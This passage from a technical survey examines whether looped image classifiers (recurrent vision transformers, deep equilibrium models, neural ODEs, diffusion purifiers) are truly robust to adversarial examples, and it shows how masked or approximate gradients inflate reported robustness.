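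An attacker could even avoid the long loop. Apart from a constant, every voltage in the simulation is a linear function of the pixel values, so the filter's state at each step is a fixed blur of the image. The only non-linear parts are the absolute value, the choice of the peak and a final rescaling. Nearly all cells reach their peak between steps 120 and 240, so an attacker could compute the blur for those steps once and reuse it for every image.

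### Vision transformers with a loop

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them in a stack of blocks, together with an extra vector, the class token, that accumulates information about the label. *RecViT* (Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš, 2024) runs the network two to four times, feeding the final class token from each pass into the next. The patches are entered again on each pass, so the researchers can change the image between passes. In the most robust version, the network receives a blurred image first and the sharp one last.

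To avoid favouring any transformer, the adversarial examples were made with PGD on three convolutional networks and then tested for transfer. The table shows accuracy on the hardest set, the examples that fooled all three networks. The pet photographs come from 37 breeds.

| Network | Pets, clean | Pets, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary transformer | 88.80% | 10.66% | 97.64% | 45.78% |
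| Ordinary transformer with blur, average of 2 passes | 86.21% | 18.20% | 97.53% | 50.96% |
| RecViT with blur, 2 passes, trained on the last answer | 86.99% | 18.93% | 97.44% | 43.89% |
| RecViT with blur, 2 passes, trained on both answers | 85.27% | 20.54% | 96.46% | 67.67% |

Repeated passes over the same sharp image did little for RecViT, whose accuracy on the attacked pet photographs was at most 13.06%. Blur accounted for most of the improvement there, since an ordinary transformer with blurred inputs came within about two points of the best 2-pass RecViT. On CIFAR-10, the recurrent connection added almost 17 points, but only when training also required a correct answer from the blurred first pass.

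These experiments all measure resistance to perturbations designed for other networks. Those perturbations may depend on fine detail that blurring removes. A white-box attacker would look for a perturbation that survives the blur, and could do so by backpropagating through the two to four passes, as Pócoš and colleagues already do in training.

Other researchers loop the transformer's blocks instead. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, replaced a stack of 12 blocks with a single block that runs 12 times. With a tenth of the parameters, it reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for the ordinary version. *Loop to Look Better* (2026) repeats a group of layers inside the image encoder of a vision-language model and adapts the number of loops to the question. Each question could lead to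 a different readout step, so the same perturbed image may need testing with several questions.

These two papers focus on how loops affect ordinary performance, but the clean results already limit what a curve of adversarial accuracy across steps could show. In the single-block network, clean accuracy stays low for about six steps and then rises sharply, so an attack can't lower it much before then. The problem is worse when a network runs past its trained number of steps. In *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers*, Gruszczynski, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network for 12 steps on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy fell from 65.8% at step 12 to 2.9% at step 60, close to the 1% expected from guessing.

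Gruszczynski and colleagues largely prevented this collapse by training the network to answer correctly after every 12 steps. A version trained for 96 steps had 63.5% accuracy at step 96 and 61.3% at step 192, so it would be suitable for measuring robustness over a long run.

However, an attacker would first have to change the training code, which cuts the gradient after every 12 steps to save memory. Because this network reads the image only once, at the start, the cuts make the gradient of any answer after step 12 with respect to the image exactly zero. PGD would then fail even if the network had no robustness. Removing the cuts restores the gradient, but it may still vanish over such a long loop. Gruszczynski and colleagues blame vanishing gradients for the lower accuracy of networks with 144 block evaluations. An attacker could also optimise the perturbation against the answer at step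 12, where backpropagation is much easier, and test whether it still works at step 192.

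## Equilibrium networks and neural differential equations

An attacker normally backpropagates through every inference step of a looped network. The standard gradient for a deep equilibrium model skips these steps and uses only the network's final state. This saves a lot of memory, and the gradient is correct if the network has reached equilibrium. If the solver stops short or someone reads the answer early, the gradient doesn't match the computation that produced the answer.

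### How the network finds its state and its gradient

Most deep equilibrium models start from a state of zero and find z* = f(z*, x) with a root solver, which looks for the state where the residual g(z) = f(z, x) − z is zero. Broyden's method, a common choice, updates the state by

z(n+1) = z(n) − α B(n) g(z(n)),

where α is a step size and B(n) is an estimate of the inverse of g's derivative matrix. The solver improves this estimate as it goes, using the states it has already visited. Each solver iteration is one inference step. The solver stops when the residual is small enough or when it reaches a maximum number of iterations.

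For the gradient, suppose that the input changes by a small amount dx and the equilibrium by dz. Both sides of the equilibrium equation must change equally, so dz = (∂f/∂z) dz + (∂f/∂x) dx. Solving for dz and applying the chain rule to a loss ℓ gives

∇ℓ = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ u, where u = (∂f/∂z)ᵀ u + ∂ℓ/∂z,

with all derivatives at z*. This method is implicit differentiation. The equation for u is another equilibrium problem, which a second solver handles. In the network z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) + x, for example, the gradient of z* comes from u = 0.9u + 1, so u = 10, and the equilibrium does move by ten times any input change.

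The formula gives the correct gradient only at the equilibrium. In the two-dimensional network from earlier, the gradient of the score is (10, 1) at equilibrium but (1, 1) after one step. To flip the step-1 answer for the input (0.2, 1), an attacker who follows the equilibrium gradient needs a perturbation of 1.10, compared with 0.85 for one who follows the step-1 gradient.

The phantom gradient is an alternative that takes less computation. Starting from the solver's last state, it runs k damped steps, z ← (1 − λ)z + λf(z, x), and backpropagates through only those steps. It is an approximation, but models trained with it tend to converge in fewer solver iterations. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) describes a newer design that allows exact gradients and needs far fewer evaluations of f. Exact gradients would remove one reason for attacks to fail, although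 they can still vanish.

### A solver that had not converged

Yang and colleagues trained equilibrium networks on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. One of them used eight solver iterations for the state and seven for the gradient, which was too few. At every iteration, applying f once more would have changed the state by at least three-quarters of its size. These are the network's accuracies under different attacks:

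| Attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 78.24% |
| PGD with the implicit gradient, 10 attack steps | 79.97% |
| PGD with the implicit gradient, 1,000 attack steps | 80.10% |
| PGD with the phantom gradient, 10 attack steps | 37.07% |
| PGD with the phantom gradient, 1,000 attack steps | 36.39% |
| Square (score-based) | 5.95% |

The network was more accurate under PGD with the implicit gradient than on clean images, and running the attack for a hundred times as many steps made no difference. Presumably this was because the network had trained on perturbations from the same faulty gradient and had learned to classify them. Attacks with the phantom gradient revealed much of the network's vulnerability, but for about 30% of images they still missed perturbations that would have fooled it.

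A network trained with implicit gradients settled with 18 iterations for the state and 20 for the gradient. One trained with phantom gradients needed only eight iterations, and its final relative residual was about 0.04. This corrects the gradient for the final answer but doesn't help an attacker who wants to change an earlier answer.

### Gradients for the intermediate states

Yang and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first keeps a running estimate of u, called the adjoint, alongside the state. It starts at zero, and each solver iteration updates it by

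v(n) = (∂f/∂z)ᵀ u(n) + ∂ℓ/∂z − u(n),
u(n+1) = u(n) − β B(n) v(n),

with the derivatives at z(n) instead of z*. Here v(n) is the amount by which u(n) fails its own equation, β is a step size, and B(n) is the matrix that the state's solver has already computed. The attacker then uses (∂f/∂x)ᵀ u(n) as the gradient. Among these estimates, u(n+1) always gave the strongest attack on state n, as one would hope, since it is the first to depend on that state.

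The second repair starts from an intermediate state z(n), runs a few damped steps and backpropagates through them. The phantom gradient does the same from the last state. The best n isn't obvious. In one network, the strongest attack on the third state came from unrolling one step from the first state. The attacker can also average the gradients from all the intermediate states.

Yang and colleagues used these attacks to test two defences that use the solver's intermediate states. Early exit stops the solver at the state that was most accurate under a standard PGD attack on a separate set of images. The averaging defence classifies the mean of all the states the solver visited. It needs little extra memory because the network only keeps a running total. An attacker who moves one state a long way may move the others less, so the mean should be harder to shift.

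The table compares two networks, one trained with phantom gradients and eight solver iterations, the other with implicit gradients and 50 iterations. All the attacks are 10-step PGD. The third column shows results for attacks that use the adjoint gradient at the final state, and the last column shows results for the strongest attack of any kind.

| Solver iterations and readout | Clean | Attack on the final state | Strongest attack |
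| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, final state | 78.03% | 49.81% | 42.67% |
| 8, early exit | 79.57% | 54.90% | 29.38% |
| 8, average | 79.67% | 51.52% | 47.12% |
| 50, final state | 73.51% | 37.77% | 36.70% |
| 50, early exit | 86.98% | 75.25% | 12.44% |
| 50, average | 75.12% | 40.20% | 39.18% |

Early exit from the 50-iteration network seemed to give 75.25% robust accuracy, about twice that of the final state, but this fell to 12.44% when the attack targeted the early state. The clean accuracies hint that the early state behaved more like an ordinarily trained network, with high clean accuracy but little robustness, probably because adversarial training computed its loss only at the final state. The rule for choosing the exit makes the problem worse because it favours the state against which the standard attack is least effective.

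Averaging held up better, adding 4.5 points to the eight-iteration network and 2.5 to the other under the strongest attack on each readout. But those attacks still relied on approximate gradients. Eight iterations are few enough for an attacker to backpropagate the loss of the averaged state through the whole solver, which would be a harder test.

Yang and colleagues compared the averaging defence with ordinary networks that had similar numbers of parameters and the same kind of adversarial training:

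| Network | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Equilibrium network, large | 79.67% | 47.12% | 48.37% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Equilibrium network, extra large | 81.17% | 51.70% | 54.09% |

Yang and colleagues describe the equilibrium networks as competitive or slightly better, which is true of the last column. But AutoAttack should be much stronger than 10-step PGD, and it was weaker on the equilibrium networks. They think AutoAttack overfits to the approximate gradients. If we take the lower figure in each row, the two equilibrium networks are 1.4 and 0.5 points less robust than their ordinary counterparts.

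Settling into an equilibrium gave no protection by itself. An equilibrium network without adversarial training had 92.53% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% under a standard PGD attack.

### Training the intermediate states

If early states are fragile because training ignored them, the obvious remedy is to include them. In their follow-up, Yang, Li and colleagues computed the adversarial training loss at a randomly chosen solver iteration each time. They also tried a change at inference, in which the network adjusts the image every second iteration so that its class probabilities become less even. Their evaluation was more thorough than the earlier one. It used 144 versions of the unrolling attack, covering eight starting states, nine lengths and two damping values, and added AutoAttack. These are the lowest robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

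| Network | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 48.51% | 49.14% |
| Equilibrium network | 47.58% | 50.33% |
| With random-state training | 48.09% | 49.64% |
| With image adjustment | 49.31% | 50.52% |
| With both | 43.79% | 51.50% |

Random-state training alone hardly changed robust accuracy but raised clean accuracy by one to three points. The combination gave the best result with TRADES and the worst with standard adversarial training. The best network's accuracy was 2.4 points higher than ResNet-18's under attack and 2.6 points lower on clean images.

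This lead might not hold under a better attack. The best network's accuracy under AutoPGD was 53.29% when the attack unrolled the third state for five steps, but 56.75% with four steps and 56.95% with six. Changing the number of steps by one therefore changed accuracy by more than the lead over ResNet-18. The best damping value also differed from the earlier paper's, so an evaluator can't simply copy the settings from one equilibrium network to the next.

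### Adaptive solvers and masked gradients

In a neural differential equation, the state follows dz/dt = f(z, t) from time 0 to a horizon T. Many implementations use DOPRI5, a solver that chooses its own step sizes. At each step it computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order estimate of the next state and divides their difference by a tolerance. If the result, err, is above 1, the solver rejects the step and tries a shorter one. Otherwise it goes on, with a next step size of roughly

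0.9 h (1/err)^(1/5),

where h is the current step size. An err of 0.1, for example, makes the next step about 43% longer. A perturbation can therefore change when the solver takes its steps and how many it takes.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) describe a design that at first seemed robust. They paired the weights of each block so that, in a linear version, the state keeps its length and no disturbance grows. They replaced only the first layer of a small ResNet with such a block and trained the network on clean images. On CIFAR-10, it had 91.57% clean accuracy and 62.35% accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, compared with 45.24% under the same attack for an ordinary ResNet trained with TRADES.

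They then varied the solver, using a larger network:

| Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 attack steps | PGD, 1,000 attack steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euler, fixed steps | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed steps | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |

All the apparent robustness disappeared with fixed steps. Ordinary neural differential equations without the paired weights showed the same pattern. Two other attacks on the small network confirmed that PGD had failed. A Carlini-Wagner attack reduced its accuracy to 0% and SPSA reduced it to 11.68%, while the TRADES network kept 39.77% and 65.97%, respectively. The SPSA result is stronger evidence against the small network's robustness because the attack was weak, with only 32 samples per attack step and 20 attack steps.

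The stability theorem did not rule any of this out. It states that a small enough input change causes only a small change in the state, but "small enough" can be far below the attacker's budget. The theorem also covers only the block, and most of the small network was an ordinary ResNet.

Huang, Yu and colleagues attribute the gradient masking to the moving solver steps. During one 1,000-step attack at a tolerance of 0.1, the end of the solver's first step moved from time 0.262 to 0.244, and at a tolerance of 0.001 the solver added an extra step near the end. Their results are better evidence that PGD failed than that the moving steps caused the failure. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which also backpropagates through the network, succeeded completely, so the gradients were usable with a margin loss. Saturation of the cross-entropy loss may therefore explain part of PGD's failure. The networks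 in the solver comparison also had different weights, because each was trained with its own solver. To separate these explanations, one could take a network trained with DOPRI5, fix the solver's steps at those for the clean image, and run PGD with both losses.

### Does a longer horizon help?

In *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation*, Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022) reject the masking explanation because networks with a horizon of 1 also used an adaptive solver, yet were less robust than a ResNet. Networks with a horizon of 100 did better, especially after training on the outputs of a ResNet teacher, and one with a horizon of 500 kept 20.24% accuracy under PGD even at a budget of 20/255. They conclude that the robustness comes from the horizon.

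Their comparison shows that an adaptive solver isn't always enough to defeat PGD. But a longer horizon usually gives the attacker a longer computation to backpropagate through, so it could increase masking as well as robustness. The paper's results can't separate these two effects, because both of its attacks follow the gradient of the loss.

Results from the same group's earlier paper point towards masking. In 2020, Chu and colleagues had tested a network with the same horizon of 500 and the same clean accuracy of 69.94%, so it may well be the same network. These are its accuracies under the two versions of PGD:

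| Attack | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020: 40 attack steps of 0.01 | 59.15% | 56.93% | 53.58% | 49.53% |
| 2022: 10 to 24 attack steps of 1/255 | 25.07% | 23.60% | 21.29% | 20.24% |

The attack with fewer and smaller steps was far more successful. If the gradients were useful, the attack with 40 larger steps should do at least about as well. Both curves are also suspiciously flat, and accuracy under the fast gradient sign method stayed at about 60.7% at all four budgets.

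The results on handwritten digits are even harder to explain as real robustness. The 2020 network kept 75.23% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, which limits true robust accuracy to about 10%. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-free Boundary Attack succeeded against the network with only 1,000 queries.

Theory also gives no reason to expect a long horizon to improve robustness, since the bound e^(KT) on the growth of a disturbance gets looser as T increases. With K = 0.1 and T = 500, it allows growth by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. The actual growth may be far smaller, and a long horizon might still bring some robustness, but the high PGD accuracies are not good evidence of it. Attacking networks with horizons of 1, 10 and 100, using both a margin loss and a long decision-based search, would settle much of the dispute.

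### Networks trained with equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation trains a network that settles into a steady state, without backpropagating errors through its layers. The network has feedback connections that reuse the feedforward weights. For a fully connected layer n, *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (2025) gives the update as

s_n(t+1) = σ(W_n s_{n−1}(t) + W_{n+1}ᵀ s_{n+1}(t)),

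where s_n is the layer's state, W_n its weights and σ an activation function. This is a recall network, with the image fixed as s_0. For learning, the network first settles freely. It then settles twice more, with its output nudged slightly towards the correct label and slightly away from it. The difference between the two resulting states determines how each weight changes.

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, tested such networks with four convolutional layers. They expected the feedback and the attractors to provide robustness without adversarial training. These are their L∞ results on CIFAR-100, where the last network trained on adversarial examples with an L2 budget of 0.5:

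| Network | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 3/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Square, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 67% | 38% | 15% | 7% | 12% |
| Equilibrium propagation | 64% | 51% | 27% | 6% | 24% |
| Adversarially trained | 62% | 60% | 51% | 17% | 32% |

Equilibrium propagation added 12 or 13 points to the ordinary network's accuracy at small budgets, but the advantage under AutoAttack was gone at 8/255. Mansingh and colleagues nevertheless give the network almost the same overall score as the adversarially trained one, 0.44 against 0.45. That score averages over several attacks, including a Carlini-Wagner attack on which the equilibrium-propagation network did much better. They ran that attack at fixed values of the constant that weights misclassification against perturbation size, not at fixed budgets, so the perturbations may have been smaller for some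 networks than for others.

They checked for masked gradients by attacking the network after different numbers of settling steps. Accuracy fell as the attack went through more steps, levelling off at 60 to 70 steps, whereas vanishing gradients should have made it rise. AutoAttack also reduced accuracy far more than the gradient-free Square attack did, as expected when gradients work. The levelling off doesn't rule out stable but misleading gradients, but there is no sign here of the gross failures seen with adaptive solvers.

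The CIFAR-10 results call for more caution because the network's accuracies under L2 PGD are identical to those under L∞ AutoAttack at all four budgets. One set was probably copied by mistake.

### Proving that no attack exists

Certified methods avoid the problem of weak attacks by proving that no perturbation within a budget changes the label. For equilibrium networks, most of this work concerns monotone models, whose weights are constrained so that exactly one equilibrium exists and a solver is guaranteed to reach it. Bounds based on contraction, such as those of Jafarpour and colleagues, are quick to compute but often loose.

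A slower approach describes the equilibrium exactly. The output y = max(0, a) of a ReLU unit is the only number that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and y(y − a) = 0. With these polynomial conditions for every unit, an optimiser can bound the worst score any allowed perturbation could cause. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) does this in three ways. The one that certified the most images took 1,350 seconds per image, and a second took 500 seconds per image. The third, based on a Lipschitz constant, took 1,500 seconds in total but certified the fewest.

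*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) instead follows a set of states through the loop. The set starts with the initial state, and each step expands it to cover every state that any allowed input could produce. Once the new set fits inside the previous one, the new set must contain every possible equilibrium, and further steps can shrink it without losing any.

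Müller and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two state units and a score of s₁ − s₂, whose sign determines the class. At the input (0.2, 0.5), the equilibrium is about (0.123, 0.085), which gives a score of 0.038. If each input can change by up to 0.05, the score stays between 0.015 and 0.062. A standard program-analysis method can't prove that the score stays positive, because it also has to cover intermediate states that are not equilibria. Their method can prove this, but the resulting certificate applies to the equilibrium and not to a network that stops early. On monotone models, they report certified accuracies 25% higher than those of earlier methods and a hundredfold gain in speed.

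Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit, and in an equilibrium network these limits need their own equilibrium. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) reports that Wei and Kolter designed a monotone model in which the limits have one. But interval and Lipschitz bounds require particular architectures and can be close to zero in deep networks on large datasets.

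### Randomised smoothing

Gao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*, used a method that works with any classifier. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

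R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.64. The sampled labels only give an estimate of p, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, here 99.9%.

The solver had to run on 10,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 12.89 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 88.33 seconds on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues saved most of this time by starting each run from the state the solver had reached for the previous copy, which is usually close to the new equilibrium.

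This shortcut makes the labels depend on one another, which invalidates the usual guarantee. In the extreme case of a solver that never moves, every sample would repeat the first label. Gao and colleagues therefore rerun a small random subset from zero with the full solver, estimate how many labels the shortcut got wrong, and subtract that share from the count before computing R. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5:

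| Network | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 solver step | 28% | 13% | 5% | 1% | 1.06 |
| 5 solver steps | 50% | 32% | 15% | 6% | 2.59 |
| 30 solver steps | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12% | 12.89 |
| 3 solver steps with reused states | 66% | 45% | 23% | 11% | 2.55 |
| ResNet-110 | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% | – |

On ImageNet, with σ = 1.0, both the full solver and the three-step shortcut certified 33% of images at a radius of 1.0, and the shortcut took 27.48 seconds per image.

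The guarantees are weak by the standards of L∞ attacks. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 0.5 covers an L∞ budget of only about 2.3/255. Covering 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, but with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is about 1.6, even if every sample gets the same label.

These certified accuracies prove that the smoothed network is more robust with 30 solver steps than with one. Its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 45% with 30 steps, while with one step it classifies only 28% of images correctly even without an attack. This difference mostly reflects how badly the network classifies after one step. The certified accuracies don't prove that the network is more robust with 30 steps than with five, because its accuracy without an attack is already 50% at five steps. Among correctly classified images, the share with a certificate at a radius of 0.5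 rises from 46% at one step to 64% at five and 67% at 30, so nearly all the gain in certified accuracy after five steps comes from better classification.

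## Defences that optimise during inference

Some defences leave a trained classifier largely unchanged and add a repeated computation solely to undo attacks. Input purification changes the image before it reaches the classifier. Many purifiers, like PixelDefend, use a generative model of ordinary images, which may be an energy-based or diffusion model. Other defences correct the classifier's internal activations while it runs.

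### One purification loop

Adaptive denoising purification (ADP), which Yoon and colleagues published in 2021, is a simple example. It uses a score network s, trained to output the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. For an input x, the defence does the following:

1. It adds Gaussian noise ξ with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that x(0) = x + ξ.
2. It updates the image ten times by x(i+1) = x(i) + α(i) s(x(i)), with a step size α(i) that depends on the current image.
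3. It classifies x(10).
4. It repeats all this with fresh noise, ten times in total, and averages the class probabilities.

Each inference step updates the image, which is the network's state. The loop uses the input only at the start, so it is an autonomous network. Each prediction takes 200 calls to the score network and ten to the classifier.

The attacker has to differentiate the averaged probabilities with respect to x. The gradient passes back through the classifier and then through ten factors of the form I + α(i) ∂s/∂x, one for each update. ADP's designers skipped these factors by treating the loop as the identity in the backward pass (BPDA), and reported 69.71% robust accuracy. But the loop consists of ordinary forward passes, so its gradient can be computed without this approximation. Croce and colleagues backpropagated through the loop, averaging over 200 noise samples at each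 of ten attack steps, and measured 33.7%. Lee and Kim (2023) measured 33.48% with a longer PGD attack in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.

Other purifiers run gradient descent on an auxiliary loss L. Each step has Jacobian I − η∇²L, where η is the step size, so an attacker who differentiates through the steps needs second derivatives of L. If the purifier uses only the sign of its gradient, as PGD does, exact differentiation gives the same result as the identity approximation, apart from clipping, because the derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere. The resulting gradient doesn't capture how a larger change to the image would alter the purifier's steps.

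### Nine defences on CIFAR-10

Croce and colleagues re-tested ADP and eight other defences. The table gives robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, or 2/255 for closed-loop control. "Static" is the accuracy of the underlying classifier alone, and "cost" is inference time as a multiple of that classifier's.

| Defence and what it does | Attack | Reported | Re-measured | Static | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
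| SODEF: passes features through a stable differential equation | AutoPGD, transferred | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control: corrects activations | AutoPGD, BPDA | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD: raises the loss summed over all classes | AutoPGD, BPDA, EoT, transferred | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary: raises confidence in the predicted class | RayS | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
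| Self-supervised purification: makes outputs for two altered copies agree | AutoPGD, BPDA on intermediate images | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+: moves the image towards what a discriminator accepts as clean | AutoPGD | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier: the same idea, with a discriminator that reads activations | AutoPGD, BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive purification: restores agreement between altered views | AutoPGD, BPDA, EoT | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
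| ADP | AutoPGD, EoT | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Five of the defences were built on a classifier that was already robust, and none improved it. Four made it worse, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, though the smaller losses could be chance, since most of these tests used only 1,000 images.

SODEF, which is closely related to the equilibrium networks, puts a neural differential equation between a feature extractor and the final layer, and trains it to have stable equilibria that attract nearby features. Its designers tested it on perturbations that AutoAttack had generated against the static model. AutoAttack's default setting again replaced failed perturbations with clean images, and accuracy was 60.9%. It fell to 52.2% with perturbations that maximised the loss, whether or not they fooled the static model. Lee and Kim later backpropagated through the solver itself and got 49.28%, more than four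 points below the static model. Presumably the perturbation has already moved the features towards the wrong class by the time they reach the stable layer, which then settles there.

The anti-adversary defence adjusts the input with two gradient steps that make the classifier more confident in its existing prediction. This almost never changes the label, so it rarely corrects a mistake. It also flattens the loss, which interferes with attacks that use gradients or scores. Under RayS, an attack that uses neither, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. Perturbations computed on the undefended classifier reduced accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

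Closed-loop control corrects each layer's activations so that a simple model of clean activations can reconstruct them. The designers reported about 50% robust accuracy at 2/255, and the 34.5% in the table comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of that test. An adaptive attack does not have to drive the corrections to zero, because the classifier can still be wrong when they are non-zero. The designers had argued that such an attack was infeasible because they thought it would have to.

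The gains that survived were on classifiers with little or no robustness of their own. ADP's gain is by far the largest, at 33.7 points for 176 times the computation, or about 0.19 points per multiple of the base computation. Self-supervised purification gains 0.007 points per multiple. ATLD+ gains the most by this measure, at 1.2, but only because it uses little computation, and its robust accuracy is still very low at 12.6%. The static classifier under HD has 63.0% robust accuracy with no extra computation, far higher than any of the four.

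AID-purifier gives a similar result on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. With perturbations of up to 12/255, it raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, or to 25.0% under a longer attack. But Croce and colleagues got more than 40% from standard adversarial training alone, so the purifier mostly compensated for a badly trained base model.

Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, describe a test-time defence that doesn't slow inference. They project the weights of the last layer onto the most robust feature directions before any test image arrives, and they report consistent gains over the base models.

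### Diffusion purification and its gradients

DiffPure, published by Nie and colleagues in 2022, purifies images with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove random noise. It first adds noise in one jump,

x(t) = √a(t) · x + √(1 − a(t)) · ξ,

where a(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. It then removes the noise gradually. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise in the current image, the defence uses this to estimate the clean image, and it mixes that estimate with slightly less noise than before. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes up to level 100 out of 1,000 and takes 100 denoising steps to come down. The noise at that level has a standard deviation about five times the size of an 8/255 perturbation. (Papers often call t the number of "forward steps", but reaching any level takes one calculation, so only the denoising steps are inference steps.)

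Backpropagating through 100 passes of a large network takes too much memory, so early evaluations approximated the gradient. Three later studies came closer to the real one. Lee and Kim attacked a shortened loop with 20 denoising steps. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, stored only the image at each step and recomputed everything else during the backward pass. They also added a loss that pushes the intermediate images away from their counterparts on the way up. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used the same kind of recomputation with 200 attack steps and 20 noise samples per step. All these results are for the same type of classifier at 8/255:

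| Gradient used by the attacker | Tested by | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity instead of the loop | Li and colleagues | 81.40% |
| Adjoint method | DiffPure's designers | 71.29% |
| Shortened loop | Lee and Kim | 51.13% |
| Whole loop | Li and colleagues | 45.83% |
| Whole loop and intermediate losses | Kang and colleagues | 45.31% |

Treating a diffusion purifier as the identity when computing gradients works badly because the purifier changes even clean images considerably. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows this by mapping purifiers' responses. JPEG compression, by contrast, stays close to the identity. The adjoint method gets the gradient by solving a second differential equation backwards, but its numerical errors can be serious. Lee and Kim tested it on a version of DiffPure with only ten denoising steps, short enough for exact backpropagation.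 Accuracy was 70.47% under the attack using adjoint gradients and 35.96% under the attack using exact gradients.

A weak attack can also make it hard to tell which version of a defence is better. GDMP, a relative of DiffPure, adds "guidance" that keeps the purified image similar to the input. Against an attack using the identity approximation, accuracy was 74% to 76% without guidance and with each of two kinds of guidance. When Lee and Kim attacked through a shortened loop, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with one kind and 6.88% with the other. Guidance pulls the purified image back towards the attacked input, much as error correction seemed to do in predictive coding networks.

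Even code meant to compute exact gradients had errors. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found that tiny rounding differences between the noise levels used in the forward and backward passes could accumulate. For one test image and DiffPure's usual 100 steps, the error was as large as the gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) had also used exact gradients in principle. When Kassis and colleagues repeated its protocol with their corrected code, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell by 25 points to 30.86%.

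MimicDiffusion is the extreme case because it generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The input therefore affects the output only through an inner gradient. If software treats this gradient as a constant, the attacker gets no useful signal, whereas the same error with Predify gives a wrong one. MimicDiffusion's designers reported robust accuracy above 92%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and measured at most 27.73%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

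### One purification or many

DiffPure draws new noise on every run, so an attacked image may get the right label on one run and a wrong one on the next. If the classifier mislabels the image on 10% of runs, a single test will usually count it as robust, but an attacker who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of success. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, call this resubmission risk.

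Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times at every attack step and counted the attack as successful if any run failed. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 17.19%. With 100 attack steps, the attacker gets up to 1,000 runs per image. This is realistic against a spam filter, which anyone can try repeatedly, but not against a login system that locks after a few failures. When the defence instead used the majority label of ten runs, accuracy was 39.45%. This isn't far below the single-run figures of about 45%, so much of the fall to 17.19% probably comes from unlucky runs. However, voting takes ten times as much computation at inference. With 256 images, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

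Wang and colleagues argue that an attack on a random purifier should concentrate on the vulnerable runs, because averaging gradients over all runs makes the attack less effective. Kassis and colleagues disagree. When they repeated that attack with corrected gradients, it beat the ordinary averaged attack by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure, and it did worse than the averaged attack on GDMP.

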